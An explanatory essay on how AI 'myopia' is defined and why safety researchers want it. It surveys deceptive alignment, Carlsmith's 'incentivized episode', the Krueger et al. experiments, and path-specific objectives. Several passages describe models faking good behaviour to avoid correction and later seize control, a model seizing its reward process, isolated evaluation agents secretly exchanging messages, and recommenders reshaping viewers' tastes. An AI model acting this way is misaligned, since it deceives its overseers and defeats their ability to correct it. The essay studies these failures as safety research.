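# Where an episode ends: value judgments in the definition of AI myopia

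## What myopia means and why safety researchers want it

In AI safety research, a system is *myopic* if the only consequences that affect its choices are those within a limited stretch of activity. A myopic system answers the current question or plays the current game, and gives no weight to anything that happens afterward. Some researchers want to build advanced AI systems this way because the failures they fear most, especially a system deceiving its developers, seem to require planning for later. The proposal also appears to need no theory of what is good for people, because it only limits the period over which consequences count, and an engineer can seemingly just specify that length of time.

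### Rewards, discounting and episodes

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the terms in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number.

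One example in the chapter is a recycling robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also drive home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and recharging earns 0. If the robot searches on a low battery and runs out of power, someone has to rescue it, and the reward is −3. The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols, so we will assume that each search brings in 2 cans on average and each wait brings in half a can. We will also assume that searching on a high battery runs it down to low one time in five, and that searching on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time.

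On a low battery, then, waiting pays 0.5 at once, recharging pays 0, and searching pays −0.5 on average (half of 2, less half of 3). What the robot ought to do depends on how much later rewards matter. The ordinary objective in reinforcement learning is a discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The *discount rate* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts with a low battery can expect a total of about 15.3 if it recharges whenever its battery is low and searches whenever it is high. It can expect only 5 if it waits forever, so it recharges. With γ = 0, every term after R₁ vanishes, and the robot always waits, because waiting earns half a can now and recharging earns nothing now. With these numbers, the robot switches from waiting to recharging at a γ of roughly 0.26.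 Reinforcement learning courses already call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", and the word isn't meant as praise. Myopia is a handicap, so it is worth having only if it rules out something worse.

An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which the rewards count. Some tasks, in the textbook's phrase, break "naturally into subsequences", such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. After each one the environment resets, and the next begins independently of how the last one finished. Other tasks have no natural breaks. The can-collecting robot's task is arguably one of these, so someone would have to decide that a shift, or a day, is an episode. Sutton and Barto are relaxed about choices of this kind. One of their exercises asks where to draw the line between a car driver and the environment, such as at the muscles, the pedals or the tyres, and whether there is any fundamental reason to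 prefer one answer or it is a free choice. Where an episode ends is mostly a matter of convenience for someone tuning a robot, but it matters more when the system's safety is supposed to depend on it.

### Why short sight looks safe

The main hope is that myopia would prevent *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system has picked up a goal that its developers did not intend. It understands that they would change the goal if they found out, so it behaves well until they can no longer correct it. Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, pointed out that such a system must gain something by cooperating now and defecting later, and that a myopic agent would not. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, argued that deception can be viewed as giving up reward now for reward later, so an agent that never makes that exchange should have no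 reason to deceive.

In a simple example, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it, while an agent that looks ahead refrains if it weighs the next episode at more than a tenth of this one. The researchers hope to see the agent press the button, even though this looks foolish, because refraining has the same structure as behaving well in training for the sake of a later payoff. One reader objected that an action in one episode shouldn't be able to change the reward in another. The reply was that the example breaks the independence between episodes on purpose, because an agent's concern for later episodes can stay invisible until something does.

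Looking ahead can also cause less sinister problems. Xu and Hubinger consider an agent whose task is to imitate a human. If it looks ahead, it might imitate badly today, for instance by giving the human an unusually simple plan, so that the human is easier to copy tomorrow. Hubinger gave a starker example in the discussion under his 2019 post. Developers train a model to predict what a human would say after consulting that same model. A far-sighted model has an incentive to return a blank page, because a human who gets no help is easier to predict. A myopic model just matches the human as closely as it can, which makes it more useful.

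Myopia also appeals to safety researchers because it looks like something they could check. Hubinger was searching for the property that is easiest to train for and verify, among those that would make every high-scoring model safe. He wanted a *mechanistic* property, one you can find by inspecting the inside of a model, because you can confirm a purely behavioural one only by trying every possible input. Myopia seemed to qualify, because if a model contains a planning process, that process either extends past the current question or doesn't. Another candidate in the same post was an agent that respects people's short-term preferences. In a reply, Wei Dai asked for a definition of "short-term preferences", noting that people may fail to recognise a valuable resource and may lose control without noticing when an argument changes their minds. Telling a system to stop at the end of the question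 seems to avoid these problems.

Some participants in that discussion disagreed. A commenter writing as TurnTrout thought myopia had "the wrong shape" for the problem. Deception benefits a system by helping it gain power, so a designer might do better to penalise gains in power directly. Abram Demski, another researcher, would rather get a system to do what people really want than distort its goals until it has no motive to cause trouble.

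Recent work still uses myopia. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines short-sighted optimization with an overseer's far-sighted approval. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses myopic optimization to construct *corrigible* goals, meaning that an agent with such a goal lets its developers change it or shut it down. The construction lets the agent reject updates to its goal without penalty, then has it myopically optimize the value it would expect if it rejected them, even though it actually accepts them.

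### One word, several properties

Researchers have used "myopia" to mean different things. Hubinger (2019) defined a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it has received, without regard to long-term consequences. Xu and Hubinger call an agent "time-limited myopic" if its discount rate is zero, and treat this as one case of a broader concept. In *Defining Myopia*, Demski (2019) admitted that he had earlier confused being myopic with working in episodes, and proposed a notation to distinguish them. He numbers the agent's decisions and rewards, and writes w(n, i) for the weight that decision n gives to reward i.

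- Absolute myopia: w(n, i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. Each decision counts only its own reward.
- Episodic myopia: w(n, i) is 1 when n and i belong to the same episode and 0 otherwise.
- Ordinary discounting: w(n, i) is γ raised to the power i − n, for the present reward and all later ones.

Absolute and episodic myopia can produce very different behaviour. In the robot example, suppose an episode is one working day and the battery charge carries over to the next. An absolutely myopic robot never recharges. An episodically myopic one recharges at ten in the morning but not just before closing time, so it starts the next day with a low battery.

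A system can also be myopic without episodes. Demski's example is a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. It should get each next item right and should not make one prediction worse to make later ones easier, but it may remember everything it has seen. Not looking ahead is different from not remembering, though the two are easy to confuse because the textbook episode ends with a reset.

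Demski also wanted "myopia" to cover agents that ignore certain *lines of influence*, a meaning that has little to do with time. A mapmaker, for example, should not alter the territory to make the map accurate. Deep learning has a roughly similar device, the *stop-gradient*, which blocks the training signal along a chosen path, so that training adjusts the model as if it had no influence by that route. Hubinger had suggested that myopia might take the form of a stop-gradient inside the agent's own model of the world. Absolute myopia, in which an agent counts only its next reward, does not make the agent ignore such influence. Demski observed that a self-fulfilling forecast earns its reward on the same step the agent issues it, so the agent still has a reason to prefer such forecasts.

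Readers understandably lost patience. One commenter went looking for a definition, found a post called *Defining Myopia*, and wrote that they had "no idea what you mean by myopia" and were more confused than before. Demski replied about five months later that he had been using the word as a "focusing object", a pointer to a cluster of related ideas, and that he thought any definition, including his own, was too hasty. Another reader then traced the term's use in AI safety back to Hubinger's post. The properties are distinct, and a system can have one without the others, so I don't attribute the confusion to careless writing, and neither did Demski.

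### What training rewards and what a system pursues

All of these properties can belong to a training process or to the system it produces. *Myopic training* rewards only near consequences. A system has *myopic cognition* if it reasons only about near consequences. Xu and Hubinger say that they want myopic cognition, that myopic training might produce it but is not enough to guarantee it, and that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic cognition is.

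The gap matters because it can hide the failure that myopia is meant to prevent. If developers score each answer separately and never reward a model for anything later, a model that cares only about the current answer will do well. So will a model with long-term plans that gives good answers to keep its developers from changing it. Both get the same scores, so the developers can't use the scores to distinguish them. Hubinger warned in 2019 that without some guarantee, a capable model might be "deceptively myopic rather than actually myopic".

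Xu and Hubinger also distinguish *reward* from *utility*, for the same reason. Reward is what the training environment gives the agent, and utility is what the agent itself is trying to maximize. The robot's reward counts cans, but the trained robot might pursue cans, the sound of cans dropping into the bin, or something with no obvious name. Setting γ to zero in the training algorithm fixes how the algorithm counts reward, but it doesn't determine what the agent's utility is or how far ahead it extends.

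### Why myopia alone guarantees little

Even a system with truly myopic cognition may be unsafe, because it may pursue the wrong thing. Xu and Hubinger imagine an imitator that sees a human buy paperclips, concludes that humans acquire paperclips, and converts the universe into them. The imitator is myopic, since it gives up nothing now for a later gain, but it has misread the human, and myopia doesn't prevent that kind of error.

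There is also a formal difficulty, because any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. At each step, the function can assign utility 1 to the action the agent takes and 0 to every other action. An agent that maximizes only its immediate utility then reproduces the whole sequence, even if that means behaving well for a year and then seizing control. In the button example, an agent whose goal is "do not press the button" refrains every time without considering the next episode, and its behavior looks exactly like that of the agent that refrains to save itself 10 points.

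A less artificial version scores each of the robot's actions on a low battery by the total discounted reward that the far-sighted robot would expect after taking it. With γ = 0.9, recharging scores about 15.3, waiting 14.2 and searching 14.0. A robot that cares only about its next score recharges, just as the far-sighted robot does, because the scores already include expected future reward. Demski raised this worry when Hubinger suggested, in a comment on *Defining Myopia*, that a safe objective should concern only the agent's output and disregard its consequences. Demski answered that any goal about the state of the world turns into a goal about outputs once someone calculates the expected value of each output. Hubinger agreed, and said that he meant a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences".

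Xu and Hubinger think the extreme cases are unlikely in practice. A goal such as "do well at training" would make a myopic agent behave deceptively, but it seems to them more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and they doubt that training, which proceeds by small local improvements, would find a path to it. They may well be right, but their claim is about which goals training tends to produce. The definition of myopia itself excludes no behaviour until someone adds a restriction on the goals.

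A developer building a myopic system has to decide where the episode ends, and what they call an episode may not be the span that training responds to. They also have to decide which effects inside the episode count, because even a short episode leaves room for harm. Demski pointed out that a system with a horizon of one second would consume all the world's resources in the first half-second if this helped it in the next, and asked how short is short enough. People also want systems whose work turns out well over months and years, so if the system doesn't judge effects beyond the episode, someone else has to.

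## How a training process determines where the episode ends

Developers might treat each game as an episode when training a chess program, or each conversation when training a chatbot. But the span over which training actually pushes a model to care about results may be different. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes this span from what developers call an episode. The report asks whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power.

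In his terms, the *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit of time that ends with a reward and that developers call an episode. The *incentivized episode* is the span of consequences that training actively punishes a model for ignoring. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins, and reward each action according to the number of coins it brings in over the next ten minutes. A model that ignores the ninth minute earns less reward, so training changes it, but ignoring the eleventh minute doesn't reduce its reward. The incentivized episode is therefore ten minutes long, even if the developers use the word "episode" for a different length of time.

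The length of training also sets an upper limit on the length of the incentivized episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can't be longer than six months, because training can't respond to anything that happens after it stops. The episode can be far shorter than that.

### The case for a definition without values

The incentivized episode is the best candidate for a boundary that can be drawn without judging what is good for people. It depends on how the training works, and engineers could test for it. They could repeat the same training many times under two conditions, one where an action on Monday changes the reward available on Tuesday and one where it doesn't. If the resulting agents behave the same way on Mondays, training isn't pushing them to act for the sake of Tuesday's reward. The result shouldn't depend on the engineers' moral or political views.

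The definition needs some stipulations. Carlsmith counts only *causal sensitivity*, in which a consequence occurs and then affects the *gradients*, which set the direction in which training adjusts the model's internal numbers. He contrasts this with a case where the model acts at time 1, a skilled forecaster supervising it predicts at time 2 how many coins the action will have brought in by time 5, and training adjusts the model at time 3. If the forecasts are perfect, the adjustments are the same as if everyone had waited until time 5. Carlsmith decides that the episode doesn't reach time 5 when the supervisor only forecasts, though one could say that it does, and he admits that a precise definition "might get tricky". One reader told him that the concept was confused, and that he had defined as impossible something that might only be rare.

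Another reader of Carlsmith's text proposed a definition that leaves out the training updates. The episode is roughly the *convex hull* of everything that lies on a path of influence from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of these things, and here it covers space as well as time. For the can-collecting robot, it includes the battery, the cans and the colleague who brings cans over. A visitor whom the robot startles in the corridor is not on any path to a reward, but the hull may still include her if she is standing between the robot and the cans.

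The two definitions disagree when an action today affects a reward tomorrow. The reader's definition joins the two days into one episode because a path connects them. Carlsmith's joins them only if training makes the agent act on the connection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are *present* and those that are *revealed*. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. Under the reader's definition, a present incentive is enough to join the days, but under Carlsmith's the training process must also reveal it.

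### Giving 10 to tomorrow's agent

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in which two players each do better by defecting but would both be better off if they cooperated. Here the players are the same agent on successive days. Each day the agent either takes 1 for itself (defects) or gives 10 to the next day's agent (cooperates), and the developers have decided to call each day an episode. The day's reward depends on what happened the day before:

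| | Agent cooperates today | Agent defects today |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperated yesterday | 10 | 11 |
| Agent defected yesterday | 0 | 1 |

Defecting always gives the agent 1 more reward today than cooperating. But an agent that always cooperates gets 10 a day from the second day on, while an agent that always defects gets 1. Carlsmith considers the argument that training must therefore eventually favour cooperation. After talking to several people who know reinforcement learning better than he does, he thinks the argument is wrong for at least some algorithms.

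*Policy gradient* methods are the clearest case. The agent's policy here is its probability of cooperating, which we can start at one half. After each day, the algorithm makes the action the agent took more likely, in proportion to that day's reward. In the simplest version, with the probability at one half, the update equals half the reward.

Suppose yesterday's agent cooperated. If today's agent cooperates, it earns 10, and the algorithm pushes toward cooperation with a strength of 5. If it defects, it earns 11, and the algorithm pushes toward defection with a strength of 5.5. Today's agent makes each choice half the time, so the average push is 0.25 toward defection. Now suppose yesterday's agent defected. Cooperating earns nothing and produces no push, while defecting earns 1 and produces a push of 0.5 toward defection. The average push is again 0.25 toward defection.

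Yesterday's gift doesn't affect the average push because it arrives before today's choice and adds the same amount to both options. For any probability p of cooperating, the average push is p(1 − p) toward defection, so the agent cooperates less and less. Even if the agent knows that cooperating would help tomorrow's agent, this knowledge doesn't change the push, because tomorrow's reward never counts toward today's action.

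Carlsmith wasn't sure about this, because the algorithm might reinforce actions according to how much better the reward was than expected. An agent that doesn't know whether yesterday's agent cooperated might expect 5.5 on average. The reward on a day that starts with a gift would then be higher than expected, which might reinforce whatever policy led to the gift. In the simple case, this doesn't happen. After a gift, cooperating earns 4.5 more than expected, which pushes toward cooperation by 2.25, and defecting earns 5.5 more, which pushes toward defection by 2.75. Without a gift, cooperating earns 5.5 less than expected, which pushes toward defection by 2.75, and defecting earns 4.5 less, which pushes toward cooperation by 2.25. In both cases, the average push is still 0.25 toward defection. Carlsmith's caution is reasonable for real training processes, which are more complicated, and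 he says he would want to work through the details of one before trusting it.

This calculation also shows why the definition needs Carlsmith's other condition, that training punishes the model for ignoring the consequence. Without that condition, the episode would include everything that the updates causally respond to. That would include yesterday, because a gift from yesterday changes the size of today's update from 0 to 5 when the agent cooperates, even though it doesn't push the updates in any consistent direction.

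The developers can lengthen the episode without changing the environment. Suppose they credit each action with all the rewards through the end of the week. Cooperating on Monday now earns a net credit of 9, because it lowers Monday's reward by 1 and raises Tuesday's by 10. An agent that can tell what day it is will learn to cooperate from Monday to Saturday and defect on Sunday.

### How an algorithm that ignores tomorrow can learn to cooperate

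*Q-learning* is another common reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a score for each action, the *Q-value*, and usually picks the action with the highest score, occasionally trying another at random. When the discount rate is zero, an action's Q-value can be the average reward that has immediately followed it so far. Later rewards don't affect it, so Q-learning with a discount rate of zero looks as short-sighted as the policy gradient method.

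However, suppose the agent in the daily dilemma has defected for some weeks and then cooperated for some weeks. Its average is close to 1 for defecting and close to 10 for cooperating, because it nearly always made the same choice as the day before. It therefore cooperates again. It does this without looking ahead, because it credits today's cooperation with a gift that came from yesterday's cooperation.

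The pattern isn't perfectly stable. When the agent defects at random after a day of cooperation, it earns 11, which raises the average for defecting. If that average overtakes the average for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, starts earning 1 a day, and the average for defecting falls again. The agent can then return to cooperating, and the two averages stay close together.

Krueger and colleagues tested this, along with policy gradients, in a similar game. Their agent also plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

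| | Agent cooperates now | Agent defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperated last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent defected last step | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always gives half a point more reward on the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The discount rate was zero throughout. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore its influence on the next step, so an agent passed the test if it defected. The agents were tiny, and the policy gradient agent had only one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting.

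With REINFORCE, an ordinary policy gradient algorithm, agents almost always passed. With Q-learning, 10 of 30 agents failed by learning to cooperate most of the time. In the runs the paper details, the agents that failed cooperated in about 80 to 90 percent of steps, and their scores for the two actions both stayed around −0.07. The other agents learned to defect, with scores of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. When the researchers ran the experiment for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, some agents kept cooperating, though the researchers hadn't proved that this would last forever.

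The Q-learning result depended on an unusual initialization. The researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection, which made defecting look bad, and set the previous action to "cooperate". Without this kind of initialization, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount rate of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce non-myopic agents.

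### Selection among whole agents

Developers often train several models and keep the best. This selection can reward behaviour that the ordinary training updates discourage. In Carlsmith's example, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the one that did best in the final game. If an agent can give up reward in early games to do better in the last one, this selection favours agents that do so, even if the ordinary updates treat each game separately.

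If an agent that always cooperates and an agent that always defects play the daily dilemma in separate copies of the environment, the cooperator earns 10 on the tenth day and the defector earns 1. Developers who copy the agent with the higher score on that day will copy the cooperator. The previous day's gift canceled out when the algorithm compared two actions by the same agent on the same day, but it affects a comparison between two agents with different pasts.

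Krueger and colleagues tested this with *population-based training*. Many agents learn in parallel, and after a fixed interval the procedure overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of agents from the best 20 percent, then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers ranked agents by their reward on the last step of the interval. Each agent still learned by REINFORCE with a discount rate of zero. The rewards were the same as before, but agents in large populations now often failed the test by cooperating. Short intervals made this more likely because selection happened more often.

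More surprisingly, cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so selection over a longer horizon doesn't fully explain it. The paper's explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which leaves it in a better position. In the paper's example, five agents always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and the procedure copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector plays against its own earlier defection and earns −1/2, so it is now the worst agent and the procedure overwrites it.

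To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the copying with a second round of REINFORCE that summed rewards over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer horizon alone caused it. Their Q-learning experiment tested the other explanation alone. Q-learning has no second round of selection, so any cooperation could come only from the link between present and past actions.

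A companion test found the same effect in ordinary prediction. A model had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero. Its best guess was zero for each, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Models given ordinary training passed the test, while those given population-based training often gave up accuracy on the current step to make the next one easier.

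These experiments date from 2020, and their agents had almost no internal structure, so we can't infer from them how strong such effects are in large models. Carlsmith expects the effects to be weak in many cases, because selection among whole agents may put much less pressure on a model than gradient descent does. He notes that the same logic extends to researchers who try several training methods and keep whichever works best, but he thinks this pressure is weak enough to set aside when estimating the risk of scheming. Even if he is right about the size of the effect, a definition that counts every selection step could extend the incentivized episode of a commercial model to include the period over which a company compares versions and decides which to develop further.

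### When separate runs are not separate

Krueger and colleagues also tried to restore the boundary. Their method, *context swapping*, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates in one copy then benefits whichever agent arrives there next, and gains no advantage over that agent. With context swapping, no agent in the Q-learning experiments cooperated more than half the time. In population-based training, the method reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated in up to 20 percent of steps. It made little difference in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training sped up changes in readers' interests.

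The method assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, much as the textbook definition assumes that each episode starts independently of the last. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes how developers set a maximum episode length in some control tasks so that an agent doesn't spend too long stuck somewhere uninteresting. This practice makes the boundary between episodes look less natural. When the limit cuts a run short, the run is only a segment of a full episode.

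The assumption can fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages, so runs that developers count as separate may not be. If such leaks occurred in training, one run could affect another run's reward, and the reader's path-based definition would put both in the same episode. Whether training would teach a run to help the others depends, as with the days in the dilemma, on whether the algorithm credits the helper with the reward its help produced.

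### Why one token is not a language model's episode

Carlsmith gives a language model's prediction of a single *token*, a word or part of a word, as an example of a badly chosen intuitive episode. Developers first train language models to predict text one token at a time and score each prediction separately, so it seems natural to call each prediction an episode and conclude that the model has no reason to prepare for later tokens.

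The reason lies in the *transformer*, the standard design for language models. At each position in a text, a transformer computes lists of numbers called *hidden states* and uses them to predict the next token. It can also use them at later positions, through a mechanism called *attention*. If the model makes a mistake at the fiftieth token, part of the cause may be something it failed to compute at the twentieth. Training adjusts every computation that contributed to the error, including the one at the twentieth token.

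Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by treating the model's parameters at each position as if they were separate. The total training signal is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

where ℓⱼ is the expected error at position j and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j = i train each computation to help with its own prediction. The terms with j > i train it to help with later ones.

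These later terms could matter a lot if the model does work at one token that is useless there but needed later, which the researchers call *pre-caching*. They could matter very little if the information that helps with the present token is also what later tokens need. The model would then leave useful traces, which the researchers call *breadcrumbs*, without doing any worse at the present token. To distinguish the two, they trained models with the j > i terms removed, using the stop-gradient device. Such a model can still read its earlier hidden states, but later errors no longer influence how it computes them. The difference in error between this myopic model and an ordinary one is the *myopia gap*.

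The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation helps. The model reads a sequence of random numbers. At each position it usually has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. A small model can do this well only if it computes each sine when the number first appears. With p at 0.1, the ordinary model had an error of 0.016 and the myopic model 0.97, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. With p at 0.01, a given sine has about a 90 percent chance of not being needed for any of the next ten answers. The ordinary model still learned to prepare, with an error of 0.096 against 1.10 for the myopic model.

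On real text the gap was much smaller. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The ordinary version had an average error of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40, a gap of 0.12. A version that couldn't read any earlier hidden states had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of context. They also trained a model to predict only the next token while reading hidden states from the finished ordinary model. Its error was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's error on the next token by only about 0.02.

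The researchers also tested Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model upward, the performance gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because the researchers started with Pythia models that had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what those models had learned. The largest model was also small by present standards, and the result doesn't show how far the trend continues.

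*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies another way one token can affect the computation at another. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to compute something because the result helps at position 40, it may also compute it at position 10, where the result is useless. The researchers call this *circuit sharing*. They split the training signal for any piece of information at a given position into three parts: the direct part from the next prediction, the pre-cached part from later predictions that use the information, and the shared part from everything else.

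They applied this method to a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so a strictly myopic model wouldn't need to track them. The direct part of the signal had no clear effect on how well the model represented these squares (95 percent confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74 on the paper's scale). The pre-cached part helped (0.55 to 3.05), and the shared part appeared to help more (2.93 to 9.91). Because of circuit sharing, developers can't infer what a model computes at a token from what is useful at that token. But circuit sharing ignores any later use of the information, so it doesn't reward the model for sacrificing the present token. In a simpler task that required two steps of attention, models without pre-caching couldn't learn the solution.

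How far ahead models prepare seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' computations mainly carried information about the next few tokens on one task, but carried a good deal about much later tokens on another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested general text with *linear probes*, simple models that predict a future token from the hidden states. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes were no more accurate than guessing based on how common each token is. Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the models may still contain information about later tokens.

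Developers can also reward anticipation directly by training a model to predict several tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) tested such methods and found that, at the scale it studied, more anticipation eventually made next-token predictions worse. This tradeoff, barely visible in GPT-2, becomes measurable when developers deliberately lengthen the span.

When a model is trained only to predict text, the text is fixed in advance, so a deliberately bad prediction can't make the next sentence easier to predict. The model's internal computation at one token can also serve later predictions, but training doesn't encourage it to give up accuracy in one prediction to influence later text. When developers train a chatbot on rewards for whole conversations, the model writes the text itself, its early words affect what follows, and the final reward reinforces all of them. One model can therefore have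 different incentivized episodes at different stages of its training.

### Whether the span is the right one, and what the model cares about

Once developers have fixed the algorithm, how it credits rewards, and any selection among models, the length of the incentivized episode is a fact about the training process. It may be hard to measure, but it does not depend on anyone's values.

Developers can't tell from this fact whether they have chosen a good episode length. In the daily dilemma, an agent that considers only the current day's reward earns 1 a day when it could earn 10. Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a failure because they were using it to represent influence that designers don't want, but they also point out that this kind of influence is sometimes desirable. For example, a collision warning system makes its own predictions false when drivers brake in response, which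 is what it is meant to do. People have to examine an effect on the future to decide whether training should encourage it.

An episode boundary can be known and still be unsafe. Carlsmith considers training with month-long episodes, in which the model's updates depend on the results of its actions thirty days later. A model that cares only about its reward within the month would still have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so increased its reward before the month ended. Shortening the episode to five minutes would rule out that plan, but it would also prevent the developers from rewarding useful work that takes weeks to show results. Developers choosing between these lengths have to weigh the risk of such a plan against the value of that work.

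The incentivized episode also doesn't determine what the trained model comes to care about, because myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. Under the ten-minute rule, a model that wants as many coins as possible over all time might earn more reward than one that wants coins within ten minutes, if the longer-term goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, though some people care about the very distant future.

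He does think episode length makes some difference. A model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice in reasoning about distant consequences, and he suspects it is more likely than one trained on five-minute episodes to end up caring about the indefinite future. He calls this intuition hazy and can't find a good justification for it. Some time limits might be simpler for a model to learn than others, but it isn't clear to him that "five minutes" is any simpler than "a month".

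## Which effects within an episode the agent may bring about

Once developers know where an episode ends, they still have to decide which effects before that point may earn reward. In a hypothetical example, a video app recommends one item after another, and an episode is one viewing session. If the app recommends item A, the viewer watches it for 5 minutes, their tastes don't change, and they watch for another 2 minutes before closing the app. If it recommends item B, the viewer watches it for only 4 minutes, but it gives them a taste for something the app has plenty of, and they watch for another 5 minutes.

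| How the developers score the choice | Item A | Item B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on this item only | 5 | 4 | A |
| Minutes in the whole session | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 5 = 9 | B |
| Minutes in the whole session, holding tastes at their baseline | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | A |

In the last row, the developers credit item B only with the minutes the viewer would have watched afterwards if their tastes had stayed the same. The episode is as long as in the row above, but the winning item changes.

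Holding tastes at their baseline also differs from shortening the episode. Suppose a viewer watches item C for 4 minutes and it doesn't affect their tastes, but it is so well made that they trust the app more and stay for another 4. If the developers score single items, A beats C by 5 to 4. If they score the whole session with tastes held at their baseline, C beats A by 8 to 7, because they exclude only the minutes that come from changed tastes.

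Viewing time is a doubtful measure even before anyone's tastes change. Shirali (2025) points out in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* that people may spend a lot of time on content that has little long-term value for them, and so accidentally signal that they want more of it.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for finding an agent's incentives from a diagram of its situation. A *causal influence diagram* has one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its reward, and a third for everything else that matters. An arrow connects two nodes when the first directly affects the second. For the video app, one arrow runs from the choice of item to the minutes spent on that item. Another runs from the choice of item to the viewer's tastes,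 and a third runs from those tastes to the minutes in the rest of the session.

The agent may have a *control incentive* over the viewer's tastes if the arrows in the causal diagram lead from its decision through those tastes to its reward. This means that changing the tastes can be a way for it to earn reward. Such a path exists when the developers count minutes over the whole session, but not when they count only minutes on the current item, because then the reward arrives before the tastes change.

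A route shows that an incentive is possible, but the numbers determine whether there is one. *Agent Incentives* (2021) says that an agent has a control incentive over a variable if its best choice would earn a different amount were the variable set to the value some other choice would have given it. An agent that counts the whole session picks item B and earns 9. It would have earned 6 if B had left tastes as A leaves them, so it has a control incentive over tastes.

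The test in an earlier version of the theory was whether the agent would gain if it could set the variable however it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticized this test because it included effects the agent could never achieve. For example, a recommender would gain more viewing minutes if the viewer had the evening off, but its choice of video can't free up the viewer's evening.

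### Taking some routes out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a general method for removing a control incentive without shortening the episode. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what reward it should earn and deliberate attempts to change it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

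They give several reasons why nobody may be able to write a suitable reward. There may be no ethical ranking of the possible outcomes, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading program profited from deliberately moving a market price. A penalty for altering the machinery that computes the agent's reward may also be unenforceable, because the altered machinery may no longer apply it.

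The method scores each action as if the delicate part of the world had developed as it would have without that action. Let a be the agent's action, ā a default action, and Z(a) the delicate state that follows from a. The two scores are then:

- Ordinary reward: U(a, Z(a))
- Path-specific objective: U(a, Z(ā))

For item B, the ordinary reward for the session is 4 + 5, and the path-specific objective is 4 + 2. The agent can still observe the viewer's tastes and respond to them, but it gets no credit for changing them.

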